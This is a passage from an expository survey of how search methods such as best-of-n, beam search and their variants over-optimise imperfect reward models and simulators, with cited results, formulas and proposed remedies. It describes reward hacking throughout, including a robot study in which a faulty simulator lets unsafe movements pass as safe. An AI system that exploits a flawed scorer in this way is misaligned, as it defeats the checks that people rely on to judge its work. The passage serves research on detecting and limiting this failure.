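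When the researchers removed one component at a time, accuracy fell from 78% to 76% without the early stop, to 75% without the grouping, and to 72% when the search built solutions step by step instead of completing them before scoring. The last result agrees with evidence from other experiments that scores for unfinished solutions are less reliable.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

Best-of-n can also choose a robot's movements. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. At each decision, the model generated up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each. Each sequence's score gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task, and a simulated robot carried out the first five control steps of the highest-scoring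 sequence.

The group deliberately introduced errors into the scorer, which was not a learned model. In one version, they added random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands. Because they had introduced the errors themselves, they could rescore every chosen movement with the correct simulator. They tested 60 tasks, with ten trials per task at each setting.

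| Tasks and simulator | Change in n | Safe completion | Trials with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, faulty simulators | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| All 60 tasks, correct simulator | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Handing over a soda can, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Five tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |

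Overall, more search helped slightly even with faulty simulators, but most of the safety gain disappeared. Khattar and colleagues chose the tasks in the last two rows after seeing the results. For the soda can, successes fell from five in ten trials to one. If a task's true success rate were 30% at both n = 5 and n = 75, there would be about a 2% chance of seeing at least five successes at n = 5 and at most one at n = 75. The study covers 180 combinations of task and error, so chance alone could produce a few such drops.

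The evidence for a decline is stronger on the tasks near people. With 18 trials per task, safe completion still fell from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with the correct simulator.

The group also counted unsafe movements that the faulty simulator had predicted to be safe. Between n = 5 and n = 75, these rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one. With position errors, they rose from 95 to 161 when the group applied a strict safety filter to the same saved candidates. The filter found no apparently safe movement at 268 decisions with n = 5, and the count excludes those decisions. With n = 75 it always found one, so some of the increase may come from including these probably dangerous situations. A filter that relies on the simulator's own predictions can't remove unsafe movements that the simulator predicts to be safe.

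Choosing at random among high-scoring movements, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, raised safe completion at n = 75 by about four percentage points for both arm errors, to 53.0% and 52.2%. Both figures are higher than the 49.8% reached by always taking the highest-scoring movement with the correct simulator. This small difference suggests that even the correct score, which covers only the next five control steps, is an imperfect proxy for completing the task safely.

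### A proposed limit on beam width

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for how wide a beam search should be. They consider one selection step with n candidates, only one of which is right. The right candidate's quality is higher than the others' by Δ. Each candidate's score is its quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

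The right candidate's expected score equals its quality. But because of the winner's curse, the expected score of the best of n − 1 wrong candidates is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) above its quality. This bonus is smaller than the quality gap if

Δ > σ√(2 ln(n − 1)).

Solving for n gives the critical pool size:

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

The critical size is very sensitive to the scorer's accuracy. It is 2.6 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8.4 if Δ is twice σ and 91 if Δ is three times σ. In the group's version of beam search, a search of width k keeps k partial solutions and writes k continuations of each, so n = k² and the largest useful width is roughly the square root of the critical size.

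The experiments used beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The two scorers were the Math-Shepherd process reward model and *perplexity*, which is lower when the generator assigns a higher probability to its own text. Perplexity requires no extra training, and the search favoured solutions with low perplexity. The table shows the share of correct answers at each beam width, where width 1 is a single attempt without selection.

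| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | −5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
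| Mistral 7B | Process reward model | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% | +8.9 |

The scorer clearly matters, but it is less clear that scoring by perplexity made answers worse. The declines for Llama and Mistral are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times the reported standard errors, while each gain with the process reward model is about twice its standard error. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because every width used the same questions. The gains are also relative to a single attempt, and best-of-16 might have achieved as much.

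These results don't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred the critical widths, 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model, from the same results that the formula is supposed to predict. They did not try widths above 4, so the turning point predicted for the process reward model remains untested. At width 4, a single run on one subject already took about a week on one graphics processor.

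The argument also has a gap. The right candidate and the best wrong one have about the same expected score at the critical size, but this doesn't make search worse than no search. The next table gives exact results for the same model when Δ is twice σ, which makes the critical size 8.4.

| Pool size | Top scorer right, one right candidate in the pool | Random member right, same pool | Top scorer right, if each draw has a 1 in 8 chance of being right |
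|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 50% | 22% |
| 8 | 71% | 12.5% | 52% |
| 16 | 59% | 6.3% | 69% |
| 100 | 32% | 1% | 95% |

The second column falls because in this model the pool grows only by adding wrong candidates. Even so, the top-scoring candidate is far more likely to be right than a random member of the pool, and it remains more likely for any positive Δ and any pool of two or more. Drawing more candidates normally adds right ones too. If one draw in eight is right, accuracy rises from 12.5% for a single draw to 95% for a pool of 100, which is well beyond the critical size.

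Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that, for best-of-n in general, a larger n never lowers the expected quality of the winner if the noise is normal and has the same spread for every candidate, whatever its quality. Dalal and colleagues come close to this conclusion, noting that beam search keeps several candidates and may continue to help beyond the width they calculate.

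Accuracy can fall below that of a single attempt only if the scorer favours wrong steps, for instance by making larger errors on them. Gui and colleagues simulated such errors and found that accuracy declined even when the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Perplexity could plausibly favour wrong steps, because the generator may assign a higher probability to a false statement in familiar wording than to a correct but unusual one.

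Dalal and colleagues looked more closely at one subject, but their results don't settle the matter. In a biology test with Mistral and perplexity, they examined 25 questions that a single attempt answered correctly and beam search got wrong. Beam search's solutions had better scores there, but it selects for better scores, so its solutions would normally score better when they are right too. They also found that the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections. If such choices are close to random, they explain why the search didn't help, but not why it made answers worse.

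### When accuracy fell, levelled off or kept rising

| Task and scorer | Search | Accuracy with more search |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, learned verifier | Best-of-n | Rose up to 400 candidates, then fell |
| Easy MATH problems, process reward model | Beam search, up to 256 candidates | Fell |
| Fairly hard MATH problems, same reward model | Beam search, up to 256 candidates | Rose |
| All MATH problems, Skywork reward models | Best-of-n, up to 128 candidates | Levelled off at about 30 |
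| Ten subjects, perplexity | Beam search, up to width 4 | Stayed level or fell |
| Ten subjects, process reward model | Beam search, up to width 4 | Rose |
| Robot control, faulty simulators | Best-of-n, up to 75 candidates | Rose slightly overall, fell on some tasks |

Search has less to gain and more to lose on easy questions than on hard ones. Almost any attempt at an easy question is right, so selection can add little, and a scorer that occasionally overrates a wrong answer can turn a success into a failure. On a hard question, the generator is usually wrong, so even an unreliable scorer can help. Average accuracy can stay level while accuracy falls on the easy questions and rises on the hard ones, as in Li and colleagues' results.

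Beam search also selects much more strongly than best-of-n with the same budget, which may be why its answers got worse on Snell and colleagues' easy problems and those from best-of-n did not.

Declines appear to be uncommon in ordinary best-of-n with recent reward models and a moderate number of candidates. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, using up to 32 candidates per question. The tasks included mathematics, science questions and programming. Few pairings showed a reliable decline, and all of those were in programming.

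In a separate test, they had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy did not reliably decline with more answers for any of them on either benchmark. When they removed the question from the input, one reward model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 answers per problem and was six points lower at 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder largely eliminated the decline, so the unfamiliar format seems to have caused more of the harm than the missing information.

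A curve that keeps rising shows the effect of more search only up to the largest number of candidates tested. A small test can easily miss rare, badly overrated answers that a larger search would find. Results with Lightman and colleagues' process reward model kept improving up to 1,860 candidates, but Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline only after 400, far more than most of these comparisons tested.

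## Limiting how hard the search pushes

A developer who can't improve the scorer can still limit how strongly a system follows it. For best-of-n, the simplest way is to reduce the number of candidates to the point where accuracy peaks. Finding that point requires testing on some problems with known answers.

### Choosing n on problems with known answers

Gui and colleagues describe a procedure for setting the limit:

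1. Have the generator write the same number of answers to each problem, for example 32, and score them all.
2. Divide the problems into two halves.
3. On the first half, calculate the accuracy of best-of-n for every n up to 32, and find the first n at which one more candidate no longer helps.
4. On the second half, check that limiting the search to this n improves accuracy.

Step 3 takes no extra sampling, because a pool of 32 answers contains every smaller group, as in the coat example. Step 4 is necessary because the limit that looks best on one set of problems probably does so partly by chance. In their tests, the researchers applied a limit only if the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were right less often than the whole pool. The limit then did about as well as soft best-of-n, which adds randomness to the selection.

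The size of the pool limits what this procedure can detect. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw affecting a fraction δ of the answers changes the accuracy of best-of-n by at most nδ, so the flaw is hard to detect until n is near 1/δ. They therefore advise against assuming that accuracy will keep rising beyond the largest n tested.

A single limit on the number of candidates, n, is also a compromise between problems. Search may start to lower accuracy after four candidates on some problems and keep raising it on others. Average accuracy can then rise, fall and rise again as n grows, so the first n at which it stops rising may not be the best.

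### Adding randomness to the selection

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where the developer sets λ. At λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the candidate with the highest score.

The table applies it to three candidates from the coat example. A is wrong (true mark 0), C is right with full working (true mark 10), and D is wrong but polished (true mark 2).

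| λ | A (score 0.15) | C (score 0.84) | D (score 0.91) | Average true mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 19.5% | 38.8% | 41.7% | 4.7 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 41.9% | 55.4% | 5.3 |
| 50 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 97.1% | 2.2 |

With a moderate λ, the rule almost never returns A, whose score is far below the others, but treats C and D as nearly equal. This suits a scorer that is reliable about large differences and unreliable about small ones. With a large λ, the difference of 0.07 between C and D almost entirely determines which of them the rule returns. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. If the same reward model used a scale from 0 to 10, λ = 4 would have the effect of λ = 40 in the table.

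In the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, a moderate amount of randomness improved safe completion when the simulated arm responded wrongly. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of searching because it ignored useful information in the scores. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of simulator error, and the researchers call the remedy modest.

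Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has only one, μ. For each question, it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates. With μ = 9, it uses 10 candidates on average and between 5 and 15 for about 94% of questions.

The random n brings the method close to exponential tilting, which earns the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the generator. Averaging the best-of-n density at score quantile u, n × uⁿ⁻¹, over the Poisson distribution gives

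(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1)),

which grows almost exponentially with u, as tilting requires. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two methods to the same average score quantile, their KL divergences differed by at most 0.007 nats. Exact tilting is impractical for a language model, because it would require summing over every possible continuation of a text.

Best-of-Poisson is near-optimal for the proxy reward, but it over-optimises like best-of-n if μ is too large, so a developer still has to find the right μ.

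### Finding the turning point

*HedgeTune*, also from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting for any of these three methods from a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It first replaces each proxy score with its quantile u. For best-of-n, it then looks for the n at which the derivative of the average true reward is zero, which means solving

average of r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ = 0,

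where r(u) is the true reward of an answer at quantile u. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that score and true reward have zero covariance among the answers that the system would return. A larger λ helps as long as the higher-scoring ones among those answers are also the better ones.

Suppose an answer whose score is at quantile u has a true reward of u, except that answers in the top 5% of scores have a true reward of zero. The average true reward of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, which is 0.45 for one candidate, 0.62 for four, 0.52 for ten and 0.07 for fifty. The derivative is zero at n = 3.9, so HedgeTune would return 4. With a very large n, soft best-of-n applied to the quantiles averages at most 0.59, so drawing fewer candidates can work better than adding randomness.

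The method relies on the true reward having only one turning point, which, as an earlier section explained, is not guaranteed.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the three selection rules using small reward models as proxies, each with 44 million parameters and trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model supplied the true rewards. Where over-optimisation occurred, they could find a value of n, μ or λ that maximised the true reward. Where the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best λ was zero, which means returning an answer without using the proxy to select it. They also ran an artificial test in which the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n.

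This method requires a sample of answers with true rewards. The experiment with small reward models used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million answers. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 30 cents per comparison, and at that rate, labelling all 10 million would cost $3 million. A developer needs far fewer labels, but they have to include enough of the highest-scoring answers. Best-of-1,000 nearly always returns an answer from the top 1% of scores, and a random sample of 1,000 answers would include only about ten of those. It is cheaper to score many answers with the reward model and label mainly the top ones.

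Khalaf and colleagues say the calibration needs to be done only once, and suggest judging answers with a language model or with a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Either judge is a stand-in for true quality, so its errors affect the chosen setting. The calibration is also specific to one generator and one reward model, since replacing either changes which answers get the highest scores.

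### What limits every selection rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect scorer. They measure the scorer's quality by its *mean squared error* ε², the average of (score − true reward)² over the generator's answers. They measure the generator's quality by the *coverage coefficient* C. This is the ratio of the probability that an ideal policy gives an answer to the probability that the generator gives it, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. If the generator is right one time in twenty and the ideal policy returns only the right answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator, the ratio is always 20, so C = 20.

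A method's *regret* is the difference between the ideal policy's average true reward and its own. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and for C of at least 16, there are cases in which the regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

This is because ε² is an average over everything the generator writes, and only 5% of that is good answers when C = 20. A scorer could underrate every good answer by 0.45, score all the others exactly, and still have a mean squared error of only 0.01. A selection rule uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish these answers from ones that deserve the low score. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for this example is 0.11.

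For best-of-n, leaving out constants and a logarithm, Huang and colleagues show that the regret is at most

C/n + √(n × ε²).

The first term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-n can return an answer up to n times as often as the generator would, so the mean squared error over the returned answers can be as high as nε². The table shows both terms for C = 20 and ε = 0.01.

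| n | C/n | √(n × ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 8,000 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

An upper limit on regret doesn't prove that best-of-n does this badly, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which it does. A rare exploit has this effect. If the scorer overrates one answer in 2,500 by 0.5, is exact on the rest, and scores the overrated answers above all others, ε is only 0.01, but best-of-2,500 returns an overrated answer 63% of the time.

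Best-of-n falls short of the limit for all methods even when the developer chooses n well. Its guarantee then depends on the cube root of C × ε², which is 0.13 in the example, while the limit depends on the square root, which is 0.045. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that n has to be large to find good answers but small to avoid the scorer's errors.

These are worst cases. With independent normal errors of equal size, as an earlier section showed, a larger n never does harm.

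### Capping how often the system returns an answer

*InferenceTimePessimism*, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two jobs. It uses n for finding answers and a second setting, β, for caution. It aims for the distribution of answers that maximises

average score − β × χ² divergence.

The *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* measures how far the system's answers have moved from the generator's, as the KL divergence does. If the system returns an answer w times as often as the generator would, the χ² divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² over the generator's answers. The best weights under this penalty are

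w = (score − c)/β if the score is above c, and 0 otherwise,

where the cut-off c makes the weights average 1. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas a KL penalty leads to the exponential weights of soft best-of-n. The method works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Calculate the cut-off c from their scores.
3. Go through a set of candidates one by one, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible.
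4. Return the first candidate accepted. If there is none, return one more draw from the generator.

Steps 3 and 4 are *rejection sampling*, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another.

Suppose the generator writes each of the four coat candidates a quarter of the time and β is 0.2, which makes the cut-off 0.52. The method never returns A. It returns B 12% of the time, C 40% and D 48%, for an average true mark of 5.9. Drawing more candidates doesn't change these shares. Best-of-n returns D, the overrated candidate, whenever it is in the pool, which happens 44% of the time with two candidates and 94% with ten.

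The protection comes from a ceiling on the weights. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1/β + 1, which is 6 in this example, however many candidates the system draws. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β and a large enough n, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β.

This limit doesn't contain n. With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(C × ε²), which matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound for all methods. More samples can still reduce the true reward if the method was doing better than its guarantee at a smaller n, but they can't push it below the guarantee. The best β depends on C and ε, which developers don't know, so they have to tune β as they would tune n.

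A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, whatever its strength. The example system in *Catastrophic Goodhart* occasionally returns an extremely rare answer. Its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, but its χ² divergence is about 50 million.

Another form of pessimism, used in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lowers the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K by drawing about 20,000 answers per problem from each generator and repeatedly selecting from subsets of 8,192. The table shows each method's change in accuracy relative to a single attempt, with the smallest and the largest of four reward models.

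| Generator | OASST (1.4B), best-of-8,192 | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ArmoRM (8B), best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weak reward model, OASST, best-of-n gave worse answers than a single attempt for every generator, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented this. With the strong one, ArmoRM, best-of-n did as well as InferenceTimePessimism or better, and for Mistral the difference was well outside the margin of error. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of selection rule. The best result with OASST was a gain of 5.2%, and both methods gained more than that with ArmoRM for every generator except Phi-3-Small.

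The comparison also favours the new method, because the table uses the best β for each case but a fixed n of 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-n performs about as well when n is chosen well. They attribute this to the benchmark's answers being either right or wrong, which makes the ratio that defines C the same for every right answer. They prove that in such cases best-of-n with a suitable n comes close to the limit for all methods. They expect their method to have a clearer advantage with finer grading, for example of whole proofs, but haven't tested this.

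Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that neither exponential nor linear weights suit every question. Their method measures how the candidates' scores are spread near the top of the scale. If very high scores are rare, it uses weights close to the exponential ones, which favour high-scoring candidates more strongly. If many answers score near the maximum, it moves towards linear weights. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, this did better than fixed rules for a range of generators and reward models. The method needs no true rewards, which makes it easier to use but also limits it, because the scores can be spread in the same way whether or not the high ones are deserved.

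### When success means winning comparisons

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favourably. Block also co-wrote the paper by Huang and colleagues. The new paper measures success by *win rate* instead of average true reward. Win rate is the probability that the returned answer is better than a fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting half.

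Sriraman and Block also measure the scorer's error differently, as the share of random pairs of answers that it puts in the wrong order. They argue that this fits reward models better, since most learn from comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten changes the mean squared error but not the order of the answers or which one best-of-n picks.

Their upper bound on the regret of best-of-n again has two parts. One is n × e × ln(1/e), where e is this pairwise error, and it grows with n as the search finds more of the scorer's mistakes. The other is the shortfall from drawing too few candidates to match the ideal policy. They also prove a lower bound on regret for every possible method. Best-of-n with the right n matches it except for a logarithmic factor, so no more elaborate selection rule can do much better in the worst case.

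The two papers don't contradict each other, because one uses average reward and the other uses win rate, and rare, excellent answers can affect average reward much more. Suppose ordinary answers have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, and one answer in 1,000 has a reward of 1. A method that misses the rare answers and returns very good ordinary ones loses 0.9 in average reward. But an ordinary answer that is better than 99% of the generator's output has a win rate of 99%, so the rare answer could add only about one percentage point. Huang and colleagues' lower bounds depend on small groups of answers with unusual rewards, and such groups hardly affect the win rate.

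For tasks where answers are either right or wrong, the two objectives are effectively the same, and both papers conclude that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. This agrees with the GSM8K results. For other tasks, the choice of objective depends on what people need. Win rate suits a chat assistant if people judge it by comparing answers. It suits a search for new molecules less well, because one exceptional find may be worth more than many slightly better ones. Win rate also penalises a dangerous answer no more than any other losing answer.

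Best-of-n still over-optimises under this objective if n is too large. Sriraman and Block address this by drawing n candidates and returning one at random from the top n/M by score, where M is fixed. With M = 50 and n = 10,000, the answer is picked from the top 200. Increasing n only makes the cut-off more precise, because the answer always comes from roughly the top 2%.

In the exploit example from an earlier section, best-of-10,000 almost always returns an exploit. The new rule returns one only 5% of the time, because about ten of the top 200 candidates are exploits. Its average true quality is about 1.5, slightly more than the 1.43 that best-of-n reaches with its best n.

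The rule uses only the order of the scores and needs no cut-off calculation or rejection sampling. Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism, whose weights depend on the size of the scores, can have many times the rule's regret on win rate, even with the best β. But M needs tuning just as n does, so they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless a developer wants to raise n without risk.

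These guarantees are more useful for comparing how different rules respond to a larger n or a more accurate scorer than for predicting what happens with a typical reward model, which none of them does. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly has a pairwise error of 0.1, and the first part of the limit for best-of-n then exceeds 1 with only five candidates. Regret can't exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative from that point on.

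*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses pairwise preferences instead of a single score for each candidate, because people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent such a circle. The proposed method, *Best-of-Nash*, estimates how often each of the n candidates would be preferred to each of the others. It then looks for the mixture of candidates that does best against its strongest opponent. The limit on its shortfall is again proportional to the preference model's error times a measure of coverage.

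### Stepping back at random

In a step-by-step search, drawing fewer candidates doesn't remove the problem, because the system consults the scorer at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues studied how quickly the scorer's errors add up. In their example with random strings of letters, the scoring error of 10% adds about 24 a's in 1,000 letters, not much more than the chance variation of 16. In 10,000 letters, it adds 238 a's while the chance variation is only 50, so correct sampling would almost never give such a result. The excess grows in proportion to the length, but chance variation grows only with the square root of the length, so the scorer's error at each step has to be half as large to keep the distortion equally small in a solution four times as long.

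In their other example, the score lags one step behind. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, and the score of a partial string ignores its last digit. Both options for the next digit therefore get the same score, so a search that only moves forward gets no guidance. But the score does show whether the previous digit was a good choice, which would help a search that could go back.

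Their method, *VGB*, moves through the tree of partial solutions at random, both forwards and backwards:

1. Start with an empty solution.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for it multiplied by the score of the partial solution it leads to.
3. Give a step back a weight equal to the score of the current partial solution.
4. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
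5. Repeat until the solution is complete.

Their experiments use this version, but the one they analyse runs for a fixed number of moves and stays where it is half of the time.

Without step 3, the search would be the forward-only method from the letter example. The step back limits the damage from scoring errors. If the scorer overrates a partial solution by 10%, the weights for entering and leaving it both rise by 10%. In the long run, these two effects cancel out for finished solutions.

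Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for scores that are always within a fixed factor of the true value, provided that the system can evaluate finished solutions exactly, through environmental feedback or some other check. The distribution of finished solutions then comes as close to the correct one as desired, even if the factor is large. Forward-only search has no such guarantee, and it fails completely in the example with late scores. If finished solutions also have only estimated scores, VGB can't reach the exact distribution, but the errors still don't multiply with length.

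With this protection, the search takes many more moves. An exact score for a partial solution equals the average score of its continuations, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The forward moves therefore have the same total weight as the step back, so the search is equally likely to go forward or back. A random walk like this needs around H² moves to get H steps from its start, or about 10,000 moves for a solution of 100 steps. The version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse needs about H³ moves, though they note that a simple change reduces this to H².

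They tested VGB mainly on how well its output matched the correct distribution. In one experiment, a small language model had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket was properly closed. They compared VGB with step-by-step versions of best-of-n and rejection sampling that made a similar number of calls to the generator, and no setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

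In another experiment, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. Forward-only search distorted the mix of short and long test cases, and VGB reduced this distortion by about a quarter. The two methods were about equal in the variety of their test cases and the types of object in them.

The method can also help without a trained scorer. Rohatgi and colleagues had the same model write 32-token English sentences without the letter e. The score of an unfinished sentence depended only on whether it contained an e and how much was left to write. Forward-only search can reach a point where every natural next word contains an e, and then has to continue with an odd one. VGB can go back and change earlier words, and a language model acting as judge rated its sentences more coherent.

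The improvements mostly required extra computation. The experiments also used small models and short texts. None measured how often a search finds the right answer to a mathematical problem, so it is unknown whether VGB would beat beam search or best-of-n on such problems.

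## Making the scorer harder to exploit

Limiting the search leaves the scorer's errors in place and misses some good answers that a longer search would find. Developers can also change the score. A larger reward model or more training data makes the score more reliable, as the experiments with gold reward models showed, but the gains come slowly. Other remedies are designed to detect or correct the particular errors that a search encounters.

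### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same data can give similar scores to ordinary answers but different scores to the answers a search selects. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, found that even best-of-n tends to select answers that different reward models are more likely to score differently. This makes sense because a second model may not overestimate the same answers as the model guiding the search. A system can detect these differences without knowing any true rewards.

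An *ensemble* scores every candidate with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- Take their mean.
- Take the lowest score.
- Take the mean and subtract λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

The table applies these rules to two candidates from the coat example, using invented scores and λ = 2. C is the correct answer and D is the polished wrong answer.

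| Candidate | Three models' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.84, 0.78, 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| D, if the models disagree | 0.91, 0.98, 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| D, if they share the error | 0.91, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

If only two of the three models overrate D, the mean still returns it, because their inflated scores outweigh the third model's low one. The other two rules return C. If all three models overrate D, every rule returns the wrong answer.

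Coste and colleagues trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on the same data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the training examples. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in one version of the experiment they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates.

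The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single models with exact labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. Ranking candidates by the ensemble's lowest score, or with a variance penalty, led to no over-optimisation in this range, but ranking them by the mean did when the labels were noisy. All five models had learned from the same wrong labels, so the benefit must come from differences in how they fitted them. These percentages are for 12,500 candidates, where a single model may already be well past its peak, so the advantage would probably be smaller over a single model used with a well-chosen number of candidates.

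### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble can correct only the errors on which its members differ. In the earlier example, where quality and error were both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the answer chosen by best-of-1,000 had an average true quality of 2.29, compared with 3.24 for the best candidate. Averaging five scorers with independent errors raises the 2.29 to 2.96. If half of each scorer's error variance comes from mistakes they all share, five scorers reach only 2.56, and an unlimited number would reach 2.65.

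Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the first stage of training on large amounts of general text, worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the seed of the later training. Both worked better than single models. Even the more varied ensembles could still be exploited, because all their members made similar errors. Shared errors are unsurprising for a bias such as a preference for length, which comes from the comparisons that every member learns from.

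*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, optimising its average score leads to the same behaviour as optimising the members' common expected score. This eliminates reward hacking if the expected score equals the true reward, but if the expected score is biased, adding members only makes the system follow the bias more exactly.

The other difficulty with ensembles is the extra computation, because every model has to score every candidate. Coste and colleagues consider the overall computation relatively small, since developers can train several copies of one pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces it by giving one network several final layers and using the lowest of their scores. Because these layers all use the same internal features, they probably share more errors than separate models would,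 and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors weaken the protection against over-optimisation.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

A single reward model can also supply a warning signal. *From Curiosity to Caution* adapts a technique that rewards a learning system for exploring unfamiliar situations, and uses it to penalise unfamiliar answers instead:

1. Have the generator answer ordinary problems. Nobody needs to label the answers.
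2. Run these answers through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the hidden states.
3. Train a second network, the *predictor*, to produce the same hidden states.
4. When choosing among new candidates, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the actual hidden states.
5. Return the candidate with the highest value of score − λ × prediction error.

The predictor makes larger errors on text less like its training examples, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is.

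The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter generator and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K problems. BigBench-Hard, the third benchmark in the table, contains difficult reasoning tasks from many areas. "Best n" is the highest accuracy at any number of candidates up to 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
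|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

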